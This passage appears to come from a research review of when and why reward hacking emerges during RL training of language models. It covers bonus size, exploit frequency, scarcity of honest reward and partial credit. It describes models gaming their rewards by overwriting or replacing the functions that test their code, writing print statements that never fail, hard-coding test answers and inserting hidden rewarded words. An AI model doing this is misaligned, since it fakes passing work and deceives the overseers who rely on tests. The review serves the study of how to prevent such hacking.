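| HealthBench | Three-part format | No hacking | |

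All of these features earned the same bonus, so something else must explain the sevenfold range in onset. Wang and colleagues point to the odds ratio, which compares how common the feature is in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. Within each dataset, hacking began later when the ratio was lower. This fits the growth rule, because the advantage depends on the total reward. If responses with self-praise have clean scores 0.2 points lower than the others, a bonus of 0.5 puts them only 0.3 points ahead. But six runs aren't enough to separate this from the effect of starting frequency, which Wang and colleagues use to explain the two runs with no hacking.

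The hacking made the models worse at following instructions. On a separate test of this skill, the model trained on VerInstruct with the clean score alone scored 33.3%, while those that had learned to hack scored between 23.7% and 27.3%.

### Changing the size of the bonus

Wang and colleagues then varied α for two of these features. They also recorded when the feature reached certain shares of the top-scoring responses:

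| Feature | α | Onset (step) | 20% share (step) | Later milestone (step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words, HealthBench | 0.3 | 133 | 139 | 168 (60% share) |
| Particular words, HealthBench | 0.5 | 91 | 93 | 111 (60% share) |
| Particular words, HealthBench | 1.0 | 70 | 80 | 100 (60% share) |
| Three-part format, VerInstruct | 0.3 | 316 | 171 | 311 (30% share) |
| Three-part format, VerInstruct | 0.5 | 301 | 171 | 311 (30% share) |
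| Three-part format, VerInstruct | 1.0 | 262 | 169 | 312 (30% share) |

Onset came sooner with a larger bonus for both features, but this is partly because onset here means the point where the bonus adds 0.1 to the average reward. That requires 33% of responses to earn the bonus when α is 0.3, but only 10% when α is 1. A run with a larger α therefore crosses the threshold sooner even if the policy behaves the same way. This probably explains most of the change for the three-part format, which reached 20% of responses at about step 170 and 30% at about step 311, whatever the bonus.

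The result for particular words is harder to dismiss, since the 20% milestone also moved, from step 139 to step 80. That measure also depends partly on α, because a response counts as top-scoring if its total reward is at least 0.99. With α = 1, every response that earns the bonus qualifies, however bad it is. Still, a larger payoff probably made hacking happen sooner here, though how much sooner is uncertain.

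The effect was smaller than the growth rule suggests. If the time to onset were inversely proportional to α, it would have fallen from 133 steps to 80 and then to 40, but it fell to 91 and then to 70. GRPO's normalization, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, could explain this. Suppose one response in a group of 16 earns the bonus, its clean score is average, and the others' clean scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. That response's advantage is then 1.3, 2.0 or 2.9 for the three values of α, so more than tripling the bonus only about doubles the advantage. Wang and colleagues don't report whether they kept the division by the standard deviation, or how many random seeds they ran for each value of α.

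After onset, the bonus mattered less. As α increased, the rewarded words took 29, 18 and 20 steps to go from a 20% share to 60%, so only the smallest bonus was noticeably slower. The three-part format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% at every value of α. Wang and colleagues conclude that growth at this stage depends mainly on how hard the feature is to produce. When they asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it succeeded 100% of the time with the particular words but only 66% with the three-part format. Normalization would also weaken the effect of α at this stage, because once many responses earn the bonus, the bonus itself accounts for much of the spread in rewards.

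All three bonuses were large compared with a clean score between 0 and 1, so the experiment doesn't test very small payoffs. With normalization, even a tiny bonus can dominate, as it did in the household-task experiments.

### Starting frequency

The AI company Prime Intellect tested how an exploit's starting frequency affects its spread. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward for using one particular word. Each run lasted 100 steps:

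| Rewarded word | Frequency before training | Steps until half the stories used it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Rare words took longer, but even "Tuesday" had a frequency of close to half by the end. Prime Intellect attributes the delay for rare words to an early search phase. However, each step used 128 responses, so a word with a frequency of 0.16% had about an 18% chance of appearing in any one step. The policy would probably have produced it within about ten steps, so most of the delay must have come from slow growth afterwards. The starting frequencies of the rarest words are rough, since the percentages match counts of 1, 2 and 3 in 640 stories.

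Starting frequency is a much worse guide when runs differ in other ways. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems, using 33 training setups. In most runs, the model could write its own version of the function that tested its code. In the others, it could pass by hard-coding the answers to the example tests. A successful exploit earned the same reward as a correct solution, so the payoff did not vary between runs.

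Onset here means the first training step at which at least half of the responses were hacks. A policy that hacked more often before training sometimes took much longer to reach that point. One possible reason is that the count of hacks includes failed attempts, which earn no extra reward.

Sampling more responses per problem could make hacking start sooner. Deng and colleagues explain this by saying that a larger group is more likely to contain a rare exploit. If each response has a 0.1% chance of using the exploit, going from 16 responses to 64 raises the chance that the group contains it from 1.6% to 6.2%. Normalization may add to the effect, because when all the other responses tie, a lone exploit gets about twice the advantage in a group of 64 that it gets in a group of 16. The expected push toward the exploit is about twice as strong in the larger group, even after averaging over four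 times as many responses.

The learning rate also changed the timing. Most runs probably never reached the 50% mark when the rate was 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of the usual 7 × 10⁻⁵. Deng and colleagues don't state this directly, but they recorded the final step as the onset for any run that didn't reach the mark, and predictions of the median onset for this setup had an error of exactly zero. Like smaller rewards, a lower learning rate may only postpone hacking.

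The onset of hacking also varied by chance between runs of the same setup. They trained each of eight setups ten times and used the median onset in five runs to predict the median in the other five. The average error was 23.5%, compared with 11.3% for SimHack, a simulator they fitted to runs of the smaller model. If CHERRL's runs vary as much, the differences in onset for the three-part format could easily be due to chance, since changing α from 0.5 to 0.3 or 1.0 shifted the onset by only 5% or 13%, respectively.

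### When honest reward is scarce

The reward for honest solutions can change when hacking starts, even if the exploit's payoff stays the same. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on medium and hard programming problems. The models could overwrite the function that tested their code, though no prompt told them to. Passing the tests earned 3 points, whether the model had solved the problem or replaced the tests.

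From the first step, the models tried to replace the tests in many responses, but they usually failed because they wrote real tests that their own code couldn't pass. After about 10 steps, they mostly went back to trying to solve the problems. From around step 25, they returned to replacing the tests, but now with print statements that could never fail, and this soon became their main approach. Both models followed the same pattern with all five random seeds. A high rate of attempts therefore didn't mean that a model had found a working exploit.

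Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to hacking because they earned so little reward from honest solutions. When the researchers switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still went back to it.

Easier problems change more than the amount of honest reward, so Wu and Tang also limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update. They lowered this limit from 50 to 10, out of 256 responses per step. The lower the limit, the sooner successful hacking took over in both models. This is good evidence that honest reward delays hacking, because the problems and the exploit's payoff stayed the same.

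The order of the problems can have a similar effect. In Deng and colleagues' runs, hacking began earlier when the easiest problems came first than it did with many other orders. They suggest this happens because the hard problems are left for later, when few correct responses compete with the exploit. They used their simulator to choose four orders that they expected to delay hacking. In real training runs, these orders delayed it by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders.

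Honest reward affects hacking differently when the exploit adds to it instead of replacing it. In another Prime Intellect experiment, the model was rewarded for following visible rules in short texts and earned a hidden reward for using the word "silver". When it had to satisfy every rule at once, which it almost never managed, half of the texts contained the word by step 38. Reaching that level was also fairly quick, at 47 steps, when only the easiest rule counted and the model always satisfied it. It took 58 steps when the visible reward was the average over all nine rules, and 77 when it was the average over seven.

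A model can write "silver" and still follow the rules, so a high visible reward doesn't reduce the word's advantage. How much the visible reward varies between texts matters more. If every text satisfies the rules, or none does, the hidden word accounts for nearly all the differences in reward. If the texts satisfy different numbers of rules, training can also reinforce following the rules. Making a task easier may therefore delay an exploit that replaces honest work, but it could speed up one that can be added to honest work.

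### Partial credit

If an exploit spreads faster when honest solutions rarely earn reward, partial credit for incomplete solutions should slow it down. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using programming problems where Qwen3-4B could overwrite the tests. With sparse rewards, a solution earned 3 points for passing every test and nothing otherwise. With dense rewards, it earned a share of the 3 points for each test it passed. They used GRPO with normalization and ran each setting with ten random seeds.

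Suppose a group contains one exploit worth 3 points and 15 wrong solutions. With sparse rewards, the wrong solutions all earn zero for correctness, and the exploit's advantage is 3.75. If partial credit gives them scores spread evenly from 0 to 2, the exploit's advantage falls to about 2.4. Wong and colleagues attribute this kind of reduction to the higher mean reward, but under normalization the wrong solutions' scores must also differ from each other. If they all earned the same partial credit, the exploit's advantage would still be 3.75.

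In the experiment, the first 50 hacks did get smaller advantages on average with dense rewards. The policy found the exploit just as early, but hacking took somewhat longer to take over. This delay was not statistically significant, and the final amount of hacking was almost the same. As a side effect of dense rewards, two runs collapsed into very long, useless responses, including one that had no loophole to exploit.
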